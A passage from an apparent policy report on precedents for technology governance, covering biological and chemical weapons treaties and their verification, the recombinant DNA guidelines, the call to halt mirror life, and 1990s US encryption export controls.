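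Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, reports that the United States and the Soviet Union removed a ban on research and a system of on-site verification from the British draft when they negotiated the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. Since 1987 the parties have also been supposed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease, but many send none, and nobody checks the reports on site.

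### The Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention, its leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the decision largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering. He supposedly said the leadership would not pay for ten medicines but would pay for one weapon.

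Four ministries or agencies ran most of the Soviet programme. Together they had 40 to 50 research and production sites and a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Theriot's review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history, puts the staff at 65,000, including support staff, while FAS's *Biological Weapons* gives a peak of 25,000 to 32,000. By 1990, according to Leitenberg, the programme had tested 13 agents for use in weapons. At least seven or eight reserve plants were ready to make thousands of tonnes of these agents within a year of an order.

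Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. A presentation from the University of Maryland (2019) describes its layers of cover. Local people were told that an institute did ordinary civilian research, and about 15 per cent of the work was civilian. Staff with some clearance were told that it worked on defence against germ attacks. Only a few were cleared to know about the weapons work, and at the virus institute Vector they numbered 30 out of 4,200, though one senior scientist said that anybody could have guessed. The KGB told employees that the Americans were secretly doing the same. American agencies had themselves spread this falsehood through a double agent until 1971, but Leitenberg doubts that it influenced the Soviet decision.

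In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people (Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments protested repeatedly, but they had no right to visit the site and could not prove their suspicions.

Proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Gorbachev knew about it but denied that it existed. Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to visits. Its negotiators obstructed the arrangement until the talks ended in 1996, and in 2014 three of the main military laboratories were still closed to foreigners.

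The University of Maryland presentation concludes that without verification a state can cheat on an arms treaty for 18 years. Its account of how Soviet leaders prepared for inspections is better evidence for the value of inspectors than the length of the deception. In November 1986 the Politburo began to discuss destroying its germ stockpiles and bomb-filling machines because the Chemical Weapons Convention, then being negotiated, would bring foreign inspectors into the country. The leadership planned to get rid of whatever inspectors would recognise as a weapon and let advanced research continue. Inspection would probably have made the programme smaller and harder to run, but not ended it.

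After Iraq's defeat in 1991, UN inspectors had the right to go almost anywhere in the country, and they noticed that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. Even so, Iraq did not admit to having an offensive biological programme until 1995.

### Why the 2001 protocol failed

From 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add what the British draft had originally contained. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence laboratories, their most secure disease laboratories and many vaccine plants. A new agency would have visited a selection of these sites and investigated suspected violations.

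On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. He said it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put security and business secrets at risk (Mahley 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). The Arms Control Association reported that he could not support it "even with changes". He also rejected the whole idea of a legally binding protocol, and the Acronym Institute wrote at the time that this shocked many delegates.

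The United States argued that inspectors could miss violations because of the nature of biological weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the US delegation had pointed out in earlier talks that inspectors can count missiles, see a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere and measure the yield of one underground. They can also check for chemical weapons agents, because these do not occur in nature as anthrax does. A plant can sterilise a fermenter before inspectors arrive and later grow a new batch from a few surviving cells. An inspection that finds nothing therefore proves little, and a guilty government could cite it as proof of innocence. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote Mahley's conclusion that the traditional approach to arms control was not workable for biological weapons.

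Drug companies also had real secrets to protect. A company's most valuable property may be a strain of bacteria or the conditions in which it grows best, and one sample could reveal either. Kellerhals (2001), in *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says*, lists two further worries, about biodefence work and export controls. The worry about export controls arose because Iran had insisted that suppliers abolish their export control groups, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Even without the American refusal, the parties might never have agreed on a text.

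Most other negotiators were prepared to accept the draft as a basis for agreement. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, report that more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported it in the days before Mahley spoke. That count slightly overstates their enthusiasm, since some delegates told the Acronym Institute that others had endorsed the text to score easy points before an expected American refusal. Britain, Sweden and Germany had long believed that well-chosen measures could verify compliance with the ban. According to Mahley (2001), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, the former American disarmament ambassador James Leonard conceded to Congress that the protocol had clear flaws but thought it would still improve American security.

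Leonard asked the more useful question, because the alternative to an imperfect protocol was no checking. A government that declares a weapons plant as a vaccine factory has to keep its purchases, staff records and output consistent with that story for years. The protocol would also have given other states a legal route to an investigation after an outbreak like the one at Sverdlovsk. These powers would have been worth having against a programme as large as the Soviet one, but Mahley was probably right about ten people with a small fermenter.

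Meeting one of his two main objections would also have made the other worse, because more intrusive visits would have caught more cheating but exposed more company secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts this deadlock when a technology's military use is hard to recognise and its civilian use is widespread.

The parties resumed serious work on verification only in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. By the end of the group's session in August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates the progress, because each agreed passage lapses if the whole report fails, and any state can block the report. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned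 language about legally binding verification. The report would not create an inspectorate, since its passages on verification mostly settle which subjects future discussions would cover. The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before the parties hold a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided when the group was created, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

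### How chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention also uses the general purpose criterion. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The treaty also includes three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which mainly determine what companies must declare and where inspectors go.

| Group | Typical chemicals | Main rules |
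|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1:** little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, ricin | A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| **Schedule 2:** limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and of mustard gas | Companies declare output and use above low limits, and larger sites receive inspections |
| **Schedule 3:** bulk industrial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Companies declare output above 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit sites above 200 tonnes |
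| **Unscheduled organic chemicals** | Many ordinary industrial products | Larger plants make a simple declaration, and inspectors visit a sample of them |

Companies report to an authority in their own country, which passes the declarations to the OPCW. In a routine inspection, the team arrives after a few days' notice, compares the plant with its declaration, and looks for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. The American Chemical Society describes these visits as cooperative. Inspectors do not need a company's recipe. A plant may cover control screens and keep unrelated documents closed, and the inspectors can set their instruments to show only chemicals from a library of weapons agents and related compounds. At plants that handle only Schedule 3 or unscheduled chemicals, a visit normally lasts no more than 24 hours.

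By June 2014, the OPCW had carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries. They covered just over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites, so about three in five sites had not been visited in 17 years of inspections. Most companies have only a small chance of being inspected in any one year.

Routine inspections cover only sites that governments have declared. To reach hidden sites, any party to the treaty can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council has 12 hours to stop an inspection that it considers frivolous or abusive, but this takes a three-quarters majority, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. That is 31 of the 41 members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.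 An accused government therefore cannot block an inspection alone, whereas a single veto can block action in the Security Council.

The accused state can still protect its secrets under the treaty's rules on "managed access". It may shroud equipment, remove sensitive papers, and limit inspectors to a few rooms that they choose at random. If it keeps them out of a place, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing illegal is happening there. It can also negotiate over the boundary of the site, so up to 108 hours (four and a half days) may pass between the team's arrival in the country and its entry to the site. That is enough time to move files or a small laboratory, but removing a nerve agent plant is much harder because residues stay in drains, walls and soil.

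No government had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, and no request has come to light since. The OPCW completed a trial run in the United States in August 2001. The United States accused Iran for years of violating the treaty but did not request an inspection. A government that requests one may have to reveal intelligence, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and may face a demand for an inspection in return. The possibility of an inspection may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure that, and the longer governments go without requesting one, the more hostile a request will look.

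The destruction of declared weapons has gone much better, though it started slowly. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian and American. According to the University of Maryland, Russia had not destroyed "one gram" by April 2001, and both countries missed the final deadline of 2012. Russia reported that it had finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last declared stocks in July 2023. OPCW inspectors checked the process throughout.

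### Syria and the Novichok poisonings

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals within a year, during a civil war. But it kept some of its capability and went on using chemical weapons.

In April 2018 a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on an apartment building in Douma, killing about 43 people (Greengarden, 2020, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The OPCW can deploy a team in under 24 hours to investigate alleged use, according to the International Peace Institute (2017), but its inspectors reached the site two weeks after the attack. The gas was chlorine, which is not on the treaty's schedules because water companies and factories use so much of it. Using it to kill people still violated the treaty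 under the general purpose criterion.

In 2018 the parties gave the OPCW the power to name those responsible for attacks in Syria. Two years later its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the agency had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The executive council told Syria to declare what it had hidden. Syria met none of the demands and denied a visa to one of the inspectors, according to Daily Times' *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia over chemical weapons*. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Russia had protected Syria in the Security Council. Inspectors gained proper access only after the Syrian government fell in December 2024.

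In March 2018, less than six months after Russia reported that it had destroyed its declared stockpile, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The Skripals survived, but a woman later died after handling the discarded container that had held the poison. In 2020 a similar agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed the poison in both cases.

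After the Salisbury attack, Western countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions, but none asked for a challenge inspection. After the Navalny poisoning, Russia invited OPCW experts and then set conditions that prevented the visit. The parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, which closed a gap in the declarations. This change would not have stopped either attack, since an assassin needs far less than a gram, which an undeclared laboratory can make.

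In both countries the agency established facts that the accused governments denied, which made their denials less credible. Punishment depended on other states, as it did in the nuclear cases, and a permanent member of the Security Council could shield itself and its ally from it.

### What explains the different results

The chemical treaty has eliminated large arsenals, and its inspectors deserve part of the credit. But Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and the two superpowers agreed on deep cuts in 1990, before the convention existed. Their armies also had less and less use for gas. Masks and suits protected trained troops reasonably well, and Zilinskas quotes a senior Soviet general, Andrian Danilevich, who said that chemical weapons had lost their significance with the arrival of nuclear ones. Both sides therefore lost little by giving up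 gas, and inspectors allowed each to see that the other was doing it.

The Soviet leadership, however, expanded its germ weapons programme for reasons other than military usefulness. Scientists wanted funds, soldiers feared an American lead in genetics, and outsiders would not be able to inspect the programme. Soviet bombers could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ-carrying intercontinental missile, and some defence officials thought the whole effort pointless. Syria, by contrast, found chlorine and sarin useful against civilians and rebels without masks, and kept using them despite inspections.

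Biological work is also easier to hide, though the Soviet programme was large, with tens of thousands of employees and fermenters that held 20,000 litres. It stayed hidden because the equipment looked civilian and foreigners could not enter. Regular visits could have given outsiders access, but they would be much less effective at detecting a small team. The chemical treaty has the same weakness, as the Novichok attacks showed.

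Inspection therefore seems to matter most when a violation has to be large. A chemical arsenal that could affect a war weighs hundreds of tonnes, but a seed culture of bacteria fits in a vial. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as one precedent for a worldwide limit on the computation used to train an AI model. The largest training runs are like a chemical arsenal in that they require a large amount of hardware, though they require less as software improves.

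Although the biological treaty is weak, the outcome has been better than many people feared. CBW Events notes that biological weapons never became widespread and credits the convention with a major part in this. Even without inspectors, a ban can help by making a weapon shameful and giving officials who oppose the weapon an argument against it. But germs act slowly, may infect the attacker's own side and are hard to aim, which would have put off many governments even without a ban. The evidence does not show how much of the outcome is due to the ban and how much to these drawbacks.

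### What civilian science lost

Neither treaty hindered civilian science much, mainly because the general purpose criterion leaves peaceful uses legal even for very dangerous substances. Nitrogen mustard is a Schedule 1 chemical, and doctors still use one form of it against cancer. The Biological Weapons Convention does not ban research, and biotechnology has grown into a large industry since the treaty took effect. Some military laboratories switched to more useful work. The United States, for example, gave former weapons buildings to its National Cancer Institute.

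Chemical companies must keep records, file declarations and sometimes host inspectors. The OPCW's budget for 2020 was about €71 million, while the world's chemical industry had sales of around €3.5 trillion, so the agency cost about €20 for every million euros of sales. Companies also bear their own compliance costs, but the main American trade association still lobbied for ratification in 1997, because it feared that the treaty's restrictions on trade with countries outside it would cost the association's members hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exports if the United States did not join.

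Importing countries make a more serious complaint, that suppliers use export controls to deny them equipment and materials for peaceful biology. Such refusals may have delayed vaccine production or research in some places, but there is no reliable estimate of the loss. The dispute was still unresolved in the talks of August 2026. Most export controls of this kind are national rules that exporters coordinate among themselves, so countries could have adopted the verification protocol that the United States rejected without tightening them.

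## How genetic engineering moved from a moratorium to graded safety rules

The Biological Weapons Convention did not ban research. In 1974, while governments were still ratifying it, a group of American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop some of their experiments. Biologists had just learned to cut DNA, the molecule that carries genes, from one species and join it to DNA from another. Bacteria that took up this "recombinant" DNA copied the foreign genes every time they divided. After seven months, safety rules replaced the pause, and these grew looser over the following years.

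### The letter and the conference

The experiments caused worry because most used *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A dangerous gene could therefore spread from a laboratory in ways nobody could predict. The National Academy of Sciences set up a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and in July 1974 its members published their request for a moratorium in *Science*.

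Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also advised caution with all animal DNA, because it might contain sequences related to tumour viruses. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would hold back some worthwhile research.

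The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone complied with the request, although no law backed it and many scientists protested. Complying was easier than it would be today because few laboratories had mastered the technique, and the letter promised an international meeting early the next year, so nobody was giving up a line of work permanently.

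That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people came, including 52 scientists from 15 foreign countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. They agreed that most of the work should resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and that it should start strict and change as knowledge improved. The most useful idea of the meeting was to breed bacteria that could not live outside a laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less.

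### How the 1976 guidelines worked

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, spent more than a year turning these principles into rules. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) records that most of the critics who wrote in about a July 1975 draft thought it too lax. The final guidelines of 23 June 1976 were stricter than the Asilomar participants had recommended.

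The NIH guidelines banned six kinds of experiment for the time being. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms, clone genes for powerful toxins such as botulinum, make plant diseases worse, spread drug resistance that would undermine a medicine, or release a recombinant organism into the environment. They also could not use more than 10 litres of culture in experiments with harmful products unless NIH's advisers made an exception. The advisers thought that using DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms was too risky even with the best containment, because a failure would do too much harm.

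Everything else received two ratings, one for the laboratory and one for the organism.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| **P1** | Ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory |
| **P2** | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that throws droplets into the air |
| **P3** | In addition, air pressure below that of the rest of the building, so that air flows inwards |
| **P4** | An isolated unit with airlocks, showers, and treatment of all air and waste |
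| **EK1** | *E. coli* K12, a laboratory strain that rarely settles in the gut |
| **EK2** | A K12 strain weakened so that at most one in 100 million could keep the foreign DNA alive outside the laboratory |
| **EK3** | An EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, shows how the ratings applied to particular sources of DNA. Suppose a biologist wanted to study a chicken gene by cutting up all of a chicken's DNA, putting the fragments into bacteria and searching for the right one:

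1. She would check that the experiment was not on the banned list.
2. She would look up birds. A random mixture of bird DNA required P3 and EK2, since it might include an unknown harmful gene or a virus hidden in the bird's cells.
3. She would put her hazard estimate and precautions in her grant application. A biohazard committee at her university would certify the laboratory, and the NIH panel that judged the science would check her estimate.
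4. If she first purified the gene to 99 per cent and had evidence that it was harmless, she could go down one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.
5. Once she had isolated and thoroughly studied a harmless bacterial clone, she could work with it at P2 and EK1.

The two scales could partly replace each other because each guarded against a failure of the other. A laboratory accident might spill a thousand bacteria. If one in 100 million survives, about one such accident in 100,000 leaves a survivor. But a litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so spilling it could leave 10,000 survivors. The rules therefore also limited volume.

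The graded rules effectively banned some experiments at most laboratories. Experiments with random fragments of human or other primate DNA required either P3 physical containment with EK3 biological containment, or P4 with EK2. No EK3 strain existed by January 1977, and only a few laboratories met the P4 standard.

The penalty for breaking the rules was the loss of NIH funding. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin genes in a carrier that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved one. The system relied heavily on researchers reporting their own violations. In 1981 NIH did withdraw grants from Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without approval.

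### Why NIH relaxed the rules

The guidelines were strict because little was known about the risks, so evidence could loosen them. In 1976 NIH had already reasoned that a foreign gene would usually be a burden to a bacterium. It calculated that a strain making up 90 per cent of a population, but growing 10 per cent more slowly than its natural rival, would fall to one cell in a million within about nine days if a generation took an hour. This reasoning does not hold for genes that help the bacterium, such as those for drug resistance, and the guidelines set stricter rules for them.

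Experiments then tested the main fears. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed studies in which people had swallowed K12, and concluded that added DNA would not turn it into an epidemic strain. When NIH scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into K12 and exposed mice to the bacteria, the virus was far less infectious than on its own. Also in 1977, biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so a random piece of animal DNA was unlikely to make a working protein in *E. coli*.

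NIH lowered many containment levels at the end of 1978 and again in 1980, and within a few years it had exempted most experiments with K12. It also gave more of the review to the local committees, which now had to include outsiders. The four physical levels survive as biosafety levels 1 to 4, which some AI developers have imitated in their safety frameworks.

The NIH guidelines were a fairly good answer to Collingridge's dilemma. NIH acted before it knew the harms, but it had promised to review the guidelines every year and could amend them without new legislation. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s, but none passed. A statute written during the alarm of 1977 would probably have been slower to change.

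### Insulin, and a clean record that is hard to interpret

In 1978 scientists working with Genentech, a two-year-old Californian company, made human insulin in bacteria, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982. Until then, diabetics had depended on insulin from pigs and cattle. Regulators approved genetically engineered human growth hormone in 1985 and a hepatitis B vaccine in 1986. The new growth hormone replaced one extracted from the glands of corpses. The older product infected more than 200 people worldwide with a fatal brain disease.

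The rules influenced the race to make insulin. Genentech's partners built the gene from laboratory chemicals, so the limits on human DNA did not apply. A rival Harvard group used DNA copied from human tissue and had to fly to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to use a P4 room. The experiment there failed because of contamination.

There is no known case of a recombinant microbe escaping from a laboratory and causing an outbreak, which was the fear in 1974. Medical uses have harmed people, including a young man who died in a gene therapy trial in 1999. The hardest case to judge is L-tryptophan, a food supplement that killed at least 37 Americans around 1989. Its manufacturer had switched to a new engineered strain of bacteria and cut back on purification at about the same time, and investigators never fully separated the effects of the two changes.

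The clean record does not show that the guidelines prevented a disaster. If K12 with chicken genes was harmless, it would have been harmless on an open bench too. Biologists have since done an enormous number of such experiments under the looser rules without the predicted harm, so the early strictness was probably unnecessary for most of this work. The argument is weaker for the banned experiments, because few people tried them while the ban lasted. Containing known disease organisms does matter. In 1978, smallpox virus from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, infected and killed a photographer who worked in the same building.

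### Who decided, who was bound, and whether the danger was real

Critics have long complained that scientists wrote their own rules. In July 1976, only one of the 14 members of NIH's advisory committee, a professor of public affairs, came from outside the sciences. Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, co-founded Genentech less than two years later. NIH did consult more widely at a public meeting in February 1976, with advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment, but by then the scientists had framed the question as one of containment.

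That framing left out much of what worried other people. The organisers at Asilomar kept the meeting to laboratory safety and set aside the ethics of altering human genes and the use of the technique in weapons. They did so because a few days of talks could settle how to build a safe laboratory but not what people should do with genetics. NIH's 1976 impact statement did include a heading on deliberate misuse. But leaving out weapons was a serious omission, because genetic engineering was already one aim of the secret Soviet germ weapons programme, and containment rules meant to guard against careless scientists do not stop a government that wants a dangerous product.

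The guidelines also had a narrow reach, since the first version bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies soon adopted it, and most companies complied voluntarily, partly to avoid legislation and lawsuits. Local government filled some of the gap. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1976, asked a panel of ordinary residents to study it, and in 1977 made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city. From 1978 Britain required all laboratories, including private ones, to notify the authorities, which shows that universal rules were possible and that the American gap was a political choice.

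Some scientists thought the precautions were a mistake. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter calling for the moratorium but later regretted it, saying that the dangers were imaginary. Later evidence supports his view of most of the experiments, but nobody had it in 1974, and the precautions were a small burden for the protection they gave. They paused some experiments for seven months and imposed tight rules for about three years. The burden would have been much greater if NIH had kept its 1976 containment levels after the evidence changed.

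### Mirror life

In December 2024 another group of scientists called for a halt to research on "mirror life", which does not exist. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life almost entirely uses left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by molecular shape, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without provoking much of a defence. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not infect or eat it either.

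The group had 38 members and published a 299-page technical report alongside an article in Science. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several members had previously seen creating a mirror organism as a long-term goal but changed their minds while doing the analysis. The group asked funders not to support work on creating mirror organisms, but wanted research on mirror molecules to continue, since these break down slowly in the body and could make good drugs.

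The signatories' proposal on mirror life rejects the central idea of the Asilomar model, that containment can make risky experiments acceptable. According to the report, as quoted by ZME Science, mirror organisms should not be created, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures". The signatories would lift the halt only if research convincingly showed that mirror life posed no severe risk. This places mirror life with the experiments banned in 1976. The stricter treatment is justified because a full test of a mirror bacterium would require making one, whereas a mistake in testing K12 in volunteers and mice would probably have done little harm.

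RAND drew the same conclusion in a 2026 strategy. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises its argument that adapting rules as research proceeds offers little protection, because there are few reliable warning signs and the first successful experiment might already be impossible to contain. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) recounts a workshop of more than 125 people that took a more gradual view. Participants discussed how governance and public dialogue might develop alongside the science, rather than whether anyone should ever do the work.

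RAND's argument depends on biology that is still uncertain. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers have pointed out that its reversed molecules might also make it harder for it to infect cells. Researchers can study some of this safely by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. But these experiments cannot reproduce a whole organism that grows and evolves, so they are unlikely to be as reassuring as the K12 studies were.

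The call has had some effect. Scientists and officials have held follow-up meetings at Asilomar, Paris and Singapore. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bars federal money for experiments that make disease organisms more dangerous. A footnote extends the funding ban to the creation of mirror organisms, an addition Wain-Hobson welcomes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. The policy is due to take effect in mid-November, and violators could lose federal research funding for up to five years.

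The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that no government has yet passed a law against mirror life and that scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature. It quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long supported tighter rules but fears that the vaguely worded American policy could prove too loose or too strict. The policy works mainly through federal grants, as the guidelines did in 1976. The administration wants legislation to cover privately funded work, but Congress would have to pass it.

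So far the halt has made scientists give up little. BBC Science Focus reports that no group is known to be building a mirror organism and that experts think overcoming the technical obstacles would take 10 to 30 years, although the European Union, the United States and China funded projects as recently as 2019. In 1974, by contrast, scientists gave up experiments they could have done the following week. The harder decisions about mirror life concern the steps towards it, such as building a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. That machinery could produce valuable drugs, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell.

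## Export controls on encryption

Controls on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons mostly cover things that people must make, store or ship. Encryption software is information, which costs almost nothing to copy. Until 2000 the United States nevertheless tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, for many years under the same law that governs sales of tanks and missiles.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Governments and armies were once almost the only users of encryption, partly because couriers had to deliver the keys by hand. In the late 1970s mathematicians developed practical public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Cheap personal computers then made encryption available to the public.

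### Encryption as a munition

Until 1996 nearly all encryption was on the United States Munitions List, so an exporter had to register with the government and get a licence from the State Department. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on licensing decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001) notes that courts could not review whether an item belonged on the list, and that officials did not have to consider whether foreigners could buy the same thing elsewhere. Charles Arthur reported in the *Independent* that unlicensed export carried up to 51 months in prison.

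Companies could generally sell foreigners encryption with 40-bit keys, while some banks and American-owned subsidiaries could have stronger versions. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home. But most companies did not want to make two versions of a product, so the export limit also affected what Americans could buy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001), the Clinton administration used this effect deliberately because it doubted that it could change the rules on domestic use.

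A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1997 a student at Berkeley used 250 workstations to test about 100 billion keys an hour, which would have tested them all in 11 hours. He found the right one after about three and a half hours.

Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. William Crowell (1997) told Congress in *Prepared Statement of William P. Crowell, Deputy Director, National Security Agency* that the same workstations would have needed 41 years on average to find a 56-bit key. An intelligence agency with a thousand times as much hardware would have needed about 20 seconds for a 40-bit key and 15 days for a 56-bit key. For a 128-bit key, Crowell estimated that all 260 million personal computers then in the world would take 12 million times the age of the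 universe.

Encryption restricted to a fixed key length also becomes easier to break as computers improve. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

### PGP and the printed book

In 1991 a Senate bill included a non-binding resolution in favour of building government access into secure communications equipment. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, feared that a ban on private encryption would follow. He wrote an email encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and gave it away in June 1991, before the Senate dropped the resolution. It soon spread around the world. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for another programmer's lawsuit, Zimmermann says human rights groups used PGP to protect witnesses in Guatemala, Burma and the Balkans.

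The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of exporting a munition. He maintained that he had not put PGP on the internet himself. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving reasons, and IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that they warned against inferring any change of policy.

By then MIT Press had published the whole program as a $55 book, in a typeface a scanner could read. The publisher had asked the State Department whether the book needed an export licence, and went ahead when it received no answer. In 1998 the American company that had bought Zimmermann's business arranged for a Swiss firm to write its own version of the program from a book of specifications, and a Dutch firm sold the result under the PGP name. The American company believed this was legal because books were exempt.

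Books were exempt from the controls, so Philip Karn, an engineer, could export one containing encryption code, but the State Department refused him a licence to export a diskette with the same code. The distinction had some logic, because typing or scanning a program takes effort and introduces errors, but this could delay a determined buyer by only days or weeks.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a way to let strong encryption spread while keeping the government's ability to listen in. Telephones would contain a government-designed chip called Clipper. The government would split a copy of each chip's key in two, and two agencies would each keep one half. Police with legal authority to tap a call would use both halves to decrypt it.

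The NSA's director, Mike McConnell (1994), argued that Clipper would make high-quality encryption easy to use. The administration adopted it for sensitive but unclassified government calls and hoped that companies would do the same. Companies refused, mainly because government agencies would hold the keys. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could block the government's access and still use the encryption.

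The administration replaced the government agencies with private key holders, renamed the scheme "key recovery", and offered easier export licences to companies that adopted it. Businesses wanted spare keys for stored files, in case an employee lost one or left in anger. They had much less use for spare keys to live conversations, but the police were just as interested in those. A group of cryptographers and computer scientists warned in a report updated in 1998 that any such system would give thieves a new way to reach the data.

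In September 1997 FBI director Louis Freeh asked Congress to require key recovery in all encryption products made in or imported into the United States. This would have closed the largest gap in the policy, since export rules did not stop criminals inside the country from using PGP. It would also have replaced a trade restriction with a rule affecting every American user. Vice President Gore said that Freeh was giving the FBI's view and that the administration had not changed its policy.

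### Bernstein and code as speech

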